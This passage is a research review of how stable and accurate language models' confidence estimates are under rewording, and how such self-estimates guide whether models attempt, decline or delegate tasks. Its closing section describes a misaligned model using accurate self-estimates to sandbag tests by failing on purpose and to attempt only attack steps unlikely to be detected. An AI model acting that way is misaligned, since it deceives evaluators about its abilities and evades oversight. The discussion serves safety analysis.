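The two sets of scores have a correlation of exactly 1 and rank the tasks identically, so their AUROC is the same. But someone who gives the model every task it rates at 60% or more would give it four tasks after the first wording and only two after the second. A correlation alone can't rule out such a difference, so a study should also report the average shift and the share of scores that cross a stated cutoff.

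Token confidence, the average probability a model assigns to the tokens of an answer, can change greatly with the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only that text. Across five open models and four sets of questions, average token confidence was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. A cutoff of 0.5 falls between these averages, so the same answer could be judged doubtful or reliable depending on the text before it.

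Some of that rise is unsurprising, because a model should assign a high probability to an answer in the context where it generated that answer. But the ranking also improved, with AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757. Most of that improvement appeared when the prompt included an instruction to give a short guess, even without mentioning confidence.

### Rewording the instructions

The scores that models state in words or numbers are steadier. *Calibration Is Not Enough* defines three properties that a confidence score should have:

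- **Robustness:** the score for the same answer stays within a small margin when the prompt is reworded.
- **Stability:** answers with the same meaning get nearly the same score.
- **Sensitivity:** answers with different meanings get different scores.

Sensitivity serves as the positive control, because a method that gives every answer a score of 0.8 is perfectly robust and stable. In a simulation, the researchers scored each answer only by how hard its question was. The scores were almost perfectly calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.83, but they could not distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

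The study compared ten methods of estimating confidence on 11 models, including GPT-4o and open models with 7 to 123 billion parameters. Some methods use token probabilities, some train a probe or a separate model, and one asks the model how confident it is. The questions came from four factual datasets: Natural Questions, SciQ, TriviaQA and PopQA. To test robustness, the researchers used ten versions of the instruction, such as "Answer the question with minimal words", and kept the question the same.

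Robustness here is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the scores across wordings. Stated confidence had a robustness of 0.98 or 0.99 on every dataset but a sensitivity of only 0.03 to 0.08, so it hardly changed with either the wording or the answer. The robustness figures exclude prompts that changed the answer, which made up 12% to 36% of the prompts, depending on the dataset.

In an appendix, the researchers reworded the request for confidence instead. Their seven versions used different scales (0 to 1, 0 to 100% and 0 to 10), different key words ("probability", "confidence" and "certainty"), and lists of phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost certain". As noted earlier, average robustness was 0.913 in this test, compared with 0.986 when they reworded the answer prompt.

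These two figures measure spread, although they look like correlations. The standard deviation of scores between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.5, so the lowest possible robustness is 0.5, not 0. A robustness of 0.913 means an average standard deviation of 0.087. With only two wordings, that would be a gap of about 17 percentage points, which could easily move a score across a cutoff.

An average can also hide rare but extreme changes. Robustness would be 0.986 if confidence scores were identical across wordings for 97.2% of questions and split evenly between 0 and 1 for the rest. At least one question did produce such a split. When asked which element has the symbol Ti, Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model gave equivalent answers under all ten instructions, but stated a confidence of 1 under five of them and 0 under the other five.

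The researchers also correlated the scores from different confidence requests for some models. Changing the scale or the key word had less effect than switching to verbal phrases. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were less consistent than larger ones, especially when they had to choose a phrase from a lettered list.

### Numbers, labels and decisions

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, made larger changes to the format. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on factual and mathematical questions. Each model expressed its confidence in three ways:

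- a whole number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea"
- a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass.

Before running the experiment, the researchers decided to treat the formats as measuring the same thing only if every pair had a rank correlation of at least 0.60. All three pairs were far below that threshold. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the answers in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

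| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and labels | 0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Labels and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

The abstract attributes this to "slightly different prompt templates", which understates the change. Choosing whether to risk a penalty is a different task from stating a number, and a small model may not account for the scoring rule properly. The numbers also varied very little, which limits how strongly they can correlate with any other measure. Of 15,000 responses, 13,121 were 90 or higher.

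The models' stated confidence still conflicts with their choices about whether to answer. A model with a chance p of being right earns p − 2(1 − p) points on average by answering, so it should answer whenever p is above two thirds. At 90%, answering would earn it 0.7 points on average. The models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. Either their stated confidence was too high or they passed too often, and the correlations don't show which.

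A cutoff also made the models in this study look far too cautious. Ghosh and colleagues compared calibrated verbal confidence with the level of agreement among ten sampled answers. The average difference between the two measures was only −0.006. With a cutoff of 0.5 for both, however, 90 questions had low verbal confidence and high agreement, and only nine had the reverse. Calibrated verbal confidence almost never reached 0.5, so nearly every mismatch between the measures had to fall on the cautious side.

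Larger models also give the same few numbers repeatedly. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its responses. GPT-5.2 gave exactly 95 for 42.1% of its answers, so changing a rule from "95 or more" to "more than 95" would reverse the decision on all of those answers. Gemini gave 100 for 68.4% of its answers, and only 79% of those were right.

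A finer scale doesn't guarantee more precise estimates. In Dai and Wang's tests, every model's confidence scores distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones modestly better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on one of 0 to 100. When they changed the scale to run from 60 to 100, the models still tended to give numbers near the top. This makes scores hard to convert between scales, because 90 is nine tenths of the way up a scale of 0 to 100 but only three quarters of the way up one of 60 to 100.

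### Two similar requests

The best evidence that stated confidence is consistent in more capable models comes from a small check in *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025), whose current version reports experiments from August 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were given 100 factual questions with two versions of the confidence request. One asked the model to rate its confidence between 0 and 1, and the other asked it to accompany the answer with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude without web search, and 0.84 and 0.86 with it.

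These are high correlations, but the requests were almost identical, and Kale doesn't report whether one version produced higher scores on average. Even without such a shift, many decisions could change. If both sets of scores followed a normal distribution and the cutoff were at the median, the share of answers on opposite sides of it would be

arccos(r) / π,

where r is the correlation. For r between 0.84 and 0.88, this is 16% to 18%. For a correlation of 0.60, the standard that Ghosh and colleagues set, it is nearly 30%. Real confidence scores cluster at a few values, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

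*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why scores can agree in ranking but differ in level. The researchers looked for the internal components that make two small models state high confidence in wrong answers. They replaced a model's wrong answer with the right one, selected cases where this sharply reduced the model's preference for high confidence numbers, and traced which components contributed most to the difference. In the main experiments, weakening the influence of the top ten components greatly improved calibration.

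They then repeated the search on Qwen2.5 3B with three other versions of the confidence question. Of the original top ten components, eight appeared again with "How certain are you that it is correct?", seven with a version that mentioned a scale from 0 to 100, and six with "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" Most of the components were layer-wide blocks. The model has 36 of these, and two random sets of ten would share about three, so the overlap is well above chance.

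The size of the effect was less consistent. Depending on the wording, replacing the wrong answer reduced the preference for high numbers by about 0.5 to 1.5 times as much as it did with the original question. Mostly the same components may therefore produce high confidence under different wordings, but to different degrees. Zhao and colleagues ran this experiment on one 3-billion-parameter model and one dataset, and they didn't test whether weakening the components also improves calibration under the new wordings.

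### Why the results differ

The studies changed different things, in different models, and summarised the results with different statistics.

| Study | What changed | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Calibration Is Not Enough* | Instruction to answer | 7 to 123 billion parameters, and GPT-4o | Robustness 0.986 |
| *Calibration Is Not Enough* | Key word, scale or verbal phrases | As above | Robustness 0.913 |
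| Kale | A phrase in the confidence request | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Correlation 0.84 to 0.88 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Confidence question | Qwen2.5 3B | 6 to 8 of 10 components recur |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Number, labels or a decision | Qwen2.5, up to 7 billion parameters | Rank correlation −0.07 to 0.25 |

The change of format probably explains much of the contrast, since verbal phrases also caused the most disagreement in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. Model size probably matters too, but no study in the table tested all three of Ghosh and colleagues' formats on a large model, so the two explanations are hard to separate. The type of question may also matter. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two prompts that asked models to check their own answers, and the wording made the most difference on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

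The statistics aren't interchangeable either. Suppose a model picks 90% or 95% at random every time it states its confidence. With two wordings, the scores match half the time and differ by five points the other half. Their average standard deviation is 0.0125, so robustness is 0.9875, slightly higher than the 0.986 in the table. But the correlation is zero. The 20-point shift in the earlier example gives a correlation of 1 and a robustness of only 0.90.

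None of these experiments changed the question itself. Kale and Nadadur did change the task in *Mirage of Mastery*, but they recorded only "feasible" or "infeasible". The models' confidence that a task was feasible may have fallen from 51% to 49% or from 95% to 5%, and the published verdicts would be the same in both cases.

### Estimates made before there is an answer

Most of these studies measure a model's confidence in an answer it has already given. Their results may not apply to feasibility judgements, which a model usually makes before attempting the task.

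A model has less evidence about a task before it starts, so the confidence it states then might depend more on the question's wording. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence stated before and after answering, although this comparison doesn't test the effect of wording. The later estimates were generally better calibrated and better at predicting which answers were right. The improvement was usually modest but was largest in mathematics, where working through a problem can reveal difficulties that aren't apparent from the question.

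An estimate made before the model answers also can't be inflated by the model's bias toward its own answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares a model's confidence in an answer presented as its own with its confidence in the same answer presented as the user's. Zhao and colleagues' experiment suggests a similar bias, because replacing the model's wrong answer with a different wrong answer reduced its preference for high numbers almost as much as replacing it with the right one. The components they found may therefore have little influence on such an estimate.

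When the answer is fixed, rewording the prompt can't change whether it is right, so the model's confidence shouldn't change either. But rewording a task the model hasn't yet attempted may change its chance of success. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, asked models questions in up to 30 paraphrases and found that some wrong answers became right when the wording changed. They needed about ten paraphrases to classify errors reliably by whether rewording could correct them, so a comparison of two wordings, like Kale's, gives little evidence of how a model handles a task in general.

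One method in *Calibration Is Not Enough* works before the model answers. It trains a probe on the model's activations at the end of the question to predict whether the answer will be correct. The probe's robustness was 0.96 to 0.98, slightly below that of stated confidence, but its AUROC was as good or better on every dataset (0.64 to 0.82, against 0.60 to 0.66 for stated confidence). Its sensitivity was zero because its input doesn't include the answer. A tester can instead check whether an advance estimate falls when the task is made impossible, for example by removing the household agent's payment tool.

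Researchers who ask for judgements in advance may prefer a yes or no answer. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses questions such as "Can you answer this without the context paragraph?" and avoids graded scales partly because models from different companies use them differently. Yes-or-no answers make models easier to compare, but they bring back the problem of the cutoff between yes and no. A direct test of stability would ask for both a yes-or-no answer and a confidence score before each attempt, using about ten wordings, and then measure how often the model succeeds with each wording.

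## Using a model's own estimate to decide whether it should attempt a task

A developer can use a model's estimate of its chance of success to decide whether the model should attempt a task, hand it to a stronger model or ask a person for help. Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that models can learn to predict which questions they will answer correctly. Recent experiments on whether such predictions lead to good decisions have had mixed results. Most models' estimates rank tasks by likelihood of success better than chance, but the estimates are far too high.

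### When an attempt is worthwhile

Suppose success earns R, failure costs C and declining earns nothing. If the chance of success is p, an attempt earns pR − (1 − p)C on average. This is positive when

p > C / (C + R).

For example, if an agent can update a customer database, a correct update might save £30 of staff time and a faulty one might cost £70 to repair. The agent should then attempt the update only if its chance of success is above 70/(70 + 30) = 70%. If the true chance is 60%, an attempt loses £10 on average. If a change of wording raises the agent's estimate from 65% to 75%, the agent will make an attempt that it would otherwise have rightly declined.

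If declining means handing the task to another person or model that earns v on average, the cutoff becomes (C + v)/(C + R). If the agent could hand the update to a stronger model that would earn £10 after its fee, it should do the update itself only when its estimated chance of success is above 80%.

A wrong decision costs (C + R) times the distance between the true chance of success and the cutoff. With the original 70% cutoff, wrongly attempting the update costs £10 if the true chance is 60%, but only £1 if it is 69%. Flips therefore cost little when the true chance is near the cutoff, and more the further away it is. A flip rate counts all flips equally, so testers also have to measure success rates to work out what instability costs.

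### Predictions before the attempt

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, then separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, so their estimates were better than chance at separating the tasks they could do from those they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although the Claude models did improve. The researchers switched off reasoning, because a model that reasons first could solve the task before giving its estimate. Models that normally reason might therefore give better estimates in ordinary use.

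Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested newer models on harder tasks, using 100 programming problems that require changes to several files. One agent attempted each task, and other agents built on the same model estimated its chance of success. Some made their estimates before the attempt, after reading the code, and others after reviewing the finished change, but none of the estimating agents could run the code.

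| Model | True success rate | Average estimate after review | AUROC before | AUROC after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The estimates made beforehand ranked the tasks slightly better for all three models, but with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. Gemini's average estimate before starting was 99%, so almost any cutoff would have let it attempt nearly every task.

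Models also have trouble ranking short questions by how hard they will find them. Ezra and colleagues asked models to sort exam questions this way, and measured actual difficulty by whether the model answered correctly and how many tokens it used. Larger models put about 70% of pairs in the right order and smaller ones about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

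### Accepting and declining paid work

To see how estimates affect decisions, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts. Completing a programming task earned $1 and failing it cost $1, so a model should accept a contract only if it thought its chance of success was above 50%. They chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them. A model that accepted everything would break even, and one that judged its own ability perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. After each accepted contract, the model learned whether it had succeeded.

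Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted most contracts at first but about half by the fifth, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and continued to break even. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's AUROC did not improve, so it had not become better at distinguishing tasks it could do from tasks it couldn't.

The model could still profit because the average profit per contract is half the difference between the share of doable tasks it accepts and the share of impossible ones it accepts. A model that accepts everything earns (1 − 1)/2 = 0. If it accepts 65% of the doable tasks and 35% of the impossible ones (invented figures), it earns 15 cents. A model that ranks tasks a little better than chance can therefore increase its profit just by becoming more selective.

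The models' decisions were roughly consistent with their stated probabilities, once the researchers allowed for each model's aversion to risk. Most of the poor decisions happened because the estimates were too high. A developer who has measured this overconfidence can correct for it by raising the cutoff, the estimated probability of success above which the model attempts a task, as long as a change of wording doesn't shift the estimates again.

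### Estimates during a long task

An agent's estimates of whether it will succeed don't reliably improve as it works and sees more evidence. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new estimate after every tool call on 499 software tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the first step.

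Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend in Claude Opus 4.5. Its average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% when it was a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate of 27%. Its confidence fell slightly more on the tasks it went on to solve than on those it failed. They had prompted the model to look for signs of confusion, which may have lowered its estimates.

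*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that an untrained 7-billion-parameter agent's early estimates of whether it would succeed ranked different household tasks well, with an AUROC of 0.825. Among repeated runs of the same task, its first estimate was close to guessing (0.529), as expected when the runs had barely begun. Over all steps, its confidence separated successful from failed runs of a task with an AUROC of 0.651, while a rule that used only the number of steps so far reached 0.750. The agent's estimates were thus more useful for choosing tasks than for deciding when to abandon one.

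### Training a model to solve or delegate

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to decide, before attempting an answer, whether to solve a question or delegate it to a stronger system. Without training, the models tried to solve nearly every question.

To establish what a model could do, the researchers had it attempt each question five times. A mathematics question counted as solvable if at least one answer was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were. The mathematics standard is lenient, since a model that succeeds on 20% of attempts will get at least one of five right 67% of the time. Because the training gave equal weight to right and wrong choices, the best policy was to attempt any mathematics question that the model had more than about a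 13% chance of answering correctly on a single attempt. By the cutoff rule, that suits a user for whom a failure does about a seventh as much harm as a success does good. The researchers also tried other standards, and a reward that included a penalty for delegating.

They compared reinforcement learning, which rewarded the right choice, with training on example choices, either alone or with an explanation written by the model itself or a stronger one. Training can change a model's abilities, so they retested each model afterwards and scored its choices against the new results. In the table of results for Qwen3 4B, F1 is the average for the two choices, and ability is the share of its original performance that the model kept.

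| Training | Mathematics, F1 | Mathematics, ability kept | Science, F1 | Science, ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% | 0.42 | 100% |
| Choices only | 0.41 | 13% | 0.31 | 21% |
| Choices with own explanations | 0.65 | 95% | 0.60 | 87% |
| Choices with a stronger model's explanations | 0.64 | 96% | 0.64 | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 101% | 0.64 | 102% |

In most cases, reinforcement learning produced the best choices about whether to attempt a task, and it preserved every model's ability to do the tasks. Training on choices alone mostly destroyed that ability.

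The trained models had learned something about their own abilities as well as about which questions are hard in general. On 722 programming problems, their choices had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with their own success rate, after controlling for the success rate of an unrelated model, OLMoE. The correlation with OLMoE's success rate, after controlling for their own, was only 0.04 to 0.09. A comparison with OLMoE alone can't rule out that the choices partly reflect what is hard for models similar to Qwen.

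The choices were also useful. Qwen3 4B answered 69% of 490 mathematics questions correctly by itself. When it delegated 73 questions of its choice to a much larger model, the pair answered 80% correctly. Delegating the same number at random gave 72%, and sending everything to the larger model gave 86%.

### When help is cheap

A good estimate can still add little if help takes little compute. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had an open model, gpt-oss-120b, state its confidence before answering competition mathematics problems. The model answered directly if its confidence was at least 70 and otherwise went through rounds of self-correction. Its confidence ranked the problems well (AUROC 0.859), and with this rule it solved 78.0% of them using an average of 45,000 tokens.

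The paper compares this method favourably with a router, a model that chooses a method for each problem. The router solved 73.8% of problems with 71,300 tokens. But always using self-correction solved 78.5% with 47,600 tokens, and the confidence estimate saved only about 5% of the tokens compared with that. When help takes little more compute than a direct attempt, a model should use it on all but the easiest problems, so an estimate rarely changes the decision.

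The model's confidence was also a poor guide to which help to use. Its confidence after answering identified wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.88, but the AUROC fell to between 0.73 and 0.76 for identifying problems that needed one of two more expensive methods in which several agents cooperate.

### Surface signs of difficulty

A model can estimate its chance of success from an internal signal or from features that make the question look difficult, such as its length, topic or number of symbols. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Ackerman tried to separate these sources in 17 model versions released since early 2024. Each model played a game in which it could answer a question itself or leave it to a teammate whose past results it had seen. The goal was for the team to answer as many questions correctly as possible.

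Ackerman compared each model's decisions about whether to answer with its results on the same questions in an earlier test, controlling for surface features and human ratings of difficulty. Many models were more likely to answer questions they had previously got right, but the correlation never exceeded 0.3. It reached nearly 0.5 when Ackerman replaced the earlier results with the spread of the model's answer probabilities. The models therefore had some access to their own uncertainty. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet used it well enough for the team to outscore its better member, and only on two of the four question sets.

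Surface features often predicted the decisions at least as well as the internal signal did. Yet nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with questions on which the model did better. For example, several models tended to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, even though they did better than average on those questions.

If a model judges its chance of success partly by how easy a question looks, its verdicts will depend on wording. Suppose its estimate is the average of its true chance of success and how easy the question looks. It has an 80% chance of solving a problem that looks 80% easy in plain language, so it estimates 80%. Technical terms and symbols make the same problem look only 40% easy, so the estimate falls to 60%. With a cutoff of 70%, the model would attempt the first version and reject the second, although its ability is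 the same. This could also explain some of the rejections in *Mirage of Mastery*, where Kale and Nadadur replaced familiar terms, even if memorised solutions played no role.

No study seems to have directly tested whether a problem's surface features affect a model's decision to attempt it. Ackerman compared different questions, which may differ in more than their surface features. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to a causal test. Suppressing certain phrases in a model's reasoning changed its confidence, but the model had written those phrases itself. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) includes self-rated difficulty and consistency under rewording, but treats them as separate signals. A direct test would write each problem in an easy-looking and a hard-looking version, then compare the model's decision and success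 rate on the two.

### Whether models act on what they know

An accurate estimate helps only if the model acts on it. In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) measured 16 models' accuracy in eight domains, then gave them agent tasks that each combined two domains. The main measure was the confident failure rate, the share of task parts in a model's weak domains that the model attempted and got wrong.

| Who decides, and with what information | Confident failure rate |
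|---|---|
| Model, no extra information | 0.600 |
| Model, shown its own scores in each domain | 0.605 |
| Model, shown its scores and told how to use them | 0.514 |
| Outside program, using the scores | 0.143 |

Wang's experiment supports the claim that showing a model its test scores doesn't make it more careful. It doesn't establish Wang's broader conclusion that models can identify their weaknesses but don't act on them, because the scores came from outside the model. A model that didn't respond to them might still have acted on its own confidence.

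The evidence for overconfidence in *MIRROR* is also weaker than it looks. Wang points out that the "MIRROR gap" is positive for every model, but it can't be negative, because it is the average absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it bets on its answers and its accuracy when it doesn't. The gap also doesn't include the model's confidence. Better evidence comes from a separate test on tasks that combined two domains, where every model had average confidence above 0.73 and accuracy below 0.54.

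Other research shows that confidence does influence simpler decisions. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option to abstain. Low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. Steering Gemma 3 27B towards high confidence made it abstain less, and steering it towards low confidence made it abstain more.

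The steering result is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers built the steering direction by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with questions on which it only slightly did. Steering along it might therefore change the preference for abstaining without changing confidence in the answer. Their statistical analysis attributes most of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the answers, which is consistent with either explanation. Still, the first result agrees with the contract experiment, where models' decisions also followed their estimates. The difference from *MIRROR* may be that abstaining was one of the listed answers in Kumaran's test, whereas Wang's agents had to interrupt a task.

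### Voting across several wordings

Asking about a task in several wordings and taking the majority verdict can remove some random errors. If each of three verdicts is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%.

If the three verdicts are always wrong on the same tasks, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single verdict.

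Real errors probably fall between these extremes. Suppose a random wording gets the right verdict 90% of the time on 60% of the tasks and 40% of the time on the rest, so average accuracy is still 70%. Voting raises accuracy on the first group to 97.2% but lowers it on the second to 35.2%, because the majority there is usually wrong. Overall accuracy rises to only 72.4%. The chance that two independent verdicts disagree changes more, falling from 30% to about 22%, so voting makes the verdicts look more reliable than they are.

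The published results suggest that errors are often shared. In *Mirage of Mastery*, GPT-4o seems to have given the same verdict on all three altered versions of most medical tasks, so a vote would rarely have changed the outcome. Different models can also share errors. The three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested agreed about whether an attempt would succeed on 87% of tasks, but they were right on only 13% of those, mostly because all three wrongly expected success. When the researchers told the models to look for bugs in the finished work, agreement fell to 44% of tasks, and the models were right on 38% of those. That comparison changed both the prompt and the available information, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference.

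Averaging probabilities also reduces random variation but not an overestimate that all the wordings share. A developer can remove that overestimate by recalibrating, which means adjusting the estimates to fit past success rates. For GPT-5.2 Codex, this reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 42 percentage points to one. However, recalibration doesn't improve how well the estimates rank successes above failures. With an AUROC of 0.58, most of the corrected estimates would probably be close to the overall success rate of 35%, and an agent with a cutoff of 50% would decline nearly every task.

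### Internal signals and external checks

A model's activations can be used to predict whether it will succeed, without asking it. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Before You Fail*, trained probes on four open reasoning models' activations at the end of a mathematics question, before the models began reasoning. The probes predicted with 97–99% accuracy whether the model would solve the question. The researchers used such signals, or expressions of doubt in the reasoning, to cut short attempts that were likely to fail, which reduced token use by 63–94% and largely preserved accuracy.

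These accuracies may not carry over to a set of questions that are all about equally hard. The questions came from several competitions, some much harder than others, and a probe could do well by detecting which questions were hard. Zhang's team warn that the signal may partly reflect difficulty. The probe that Yang and colleagues tested on their solve-or-delegate questions did worse, with an F1 of about 0.70 in mathematics, while reinforcement learning reached about 0.85 in the same comparison. Rewording a question can also change a probe's estimate, because it changes the activations. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, a probe's estimates varied slightly more between wordings than the model's stated confidence did.

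An external check can use evidence that doesn't depend on the model's opinion. The outside program in *MIRROR* used measured accuracy in each domain, so rewording a task would change the program's decision only if the task then seemed to belong to another domain. Confident failures fell from 0.600 to 0.143, but this overstates the benefit because tasks that the program hands over can't count as failures.

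Overall success is a more informative measure, and it rose from 37.3% to 47.5% when Wang assumed that whoever took over was right 50.2% of the time. The model would have succeeded on about 39% of the tasks handed over. Handing over weak-domain tasks at random would give a similar figure, since models failed about 60% of them. Domain scores can identify a model's weak domains, but not which tasks it could do within them.

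The best choice depends on the developer's access and data. Voting requires no access to the model's internals and no record of past results, but it corrects only errors that vary between wordings. A probe requires access to the activations and labelled examples. External records work with any model and give the estimates that change least when a task is reworded, but someone has to collect them, and they are of little use for an unusual task.

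### Models that underrate themselves

Underestimates are less common than overestimates in these experiments. Kaddour and colleagues found that on tasks the agents had completed successfully, 11% of the estimates were below 30%. On failed tasks, 62% of the estimates were 70% or higher.

The most extreme reports of underconfidence are anecdotal. In one person's informal trials, Claude Opus 4.5 had to multiply 12 pairs of numbers, the longest with 14 digits each, and usually gave up after the first few. When the prompt required it to attempt every problem and check each answer by a second method, it got all 12 right, even though it still estimated its chance of solving the longest ones at below 1%. Its estimated chance of correctly multiplying two nine-digit numbers rose from 0.1% to at least 15% when the prompt asked it to solve the problem after giving the estimate. The tester ran each condition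 only four times and discarded one run as an outlier.

Underestimates are also harder to detect in ordinary use, because an agent that wrongly declines a task leaves no evidence that it would have succeeded, whereas failures on attempted tasks can be recorded. A developer can find underestimates by having the model attempt a random sample of the tasks it declines, limited to those where failure would do little harm.

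### Benefits and risks for safety

If a model can accurately estimate which tasks it can do, it can decline those it would do badly, request confirmation before taking a step it can't reverse, and refer difficult cases to people. Stable estimates also make its behaviour easier to predict, because an accidental change of wording is less likely to make it attempt a task it would otherwise refuse.

The same ability would make a misused or misaligned model more effective. Barkan and colleagues point out that in some harmful activities, such as a cyberattack, a failed step can lead to detection. A model that can predict its failures could attempt only the steps likely to succeed.

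Accurate self-estimates would also help a model that deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. Suppose it can solve 80 of 100 problems but wants to score 50. If it believes it can solve all 100, it will fail 50 on purpose and solve only about 40 of the rest. Barkan's team argue that for the models they tested, such errors would be large enough to notice.

Overconfidence therefore limits some of these risks at present, but developers can't count on it to last. Yang and colleagues trained small models with a simple reward for choosing correctly which mathematics questions to attempt, and the models became much better at it. Some of that improvement carried over to programming problems, which were not part of the training.
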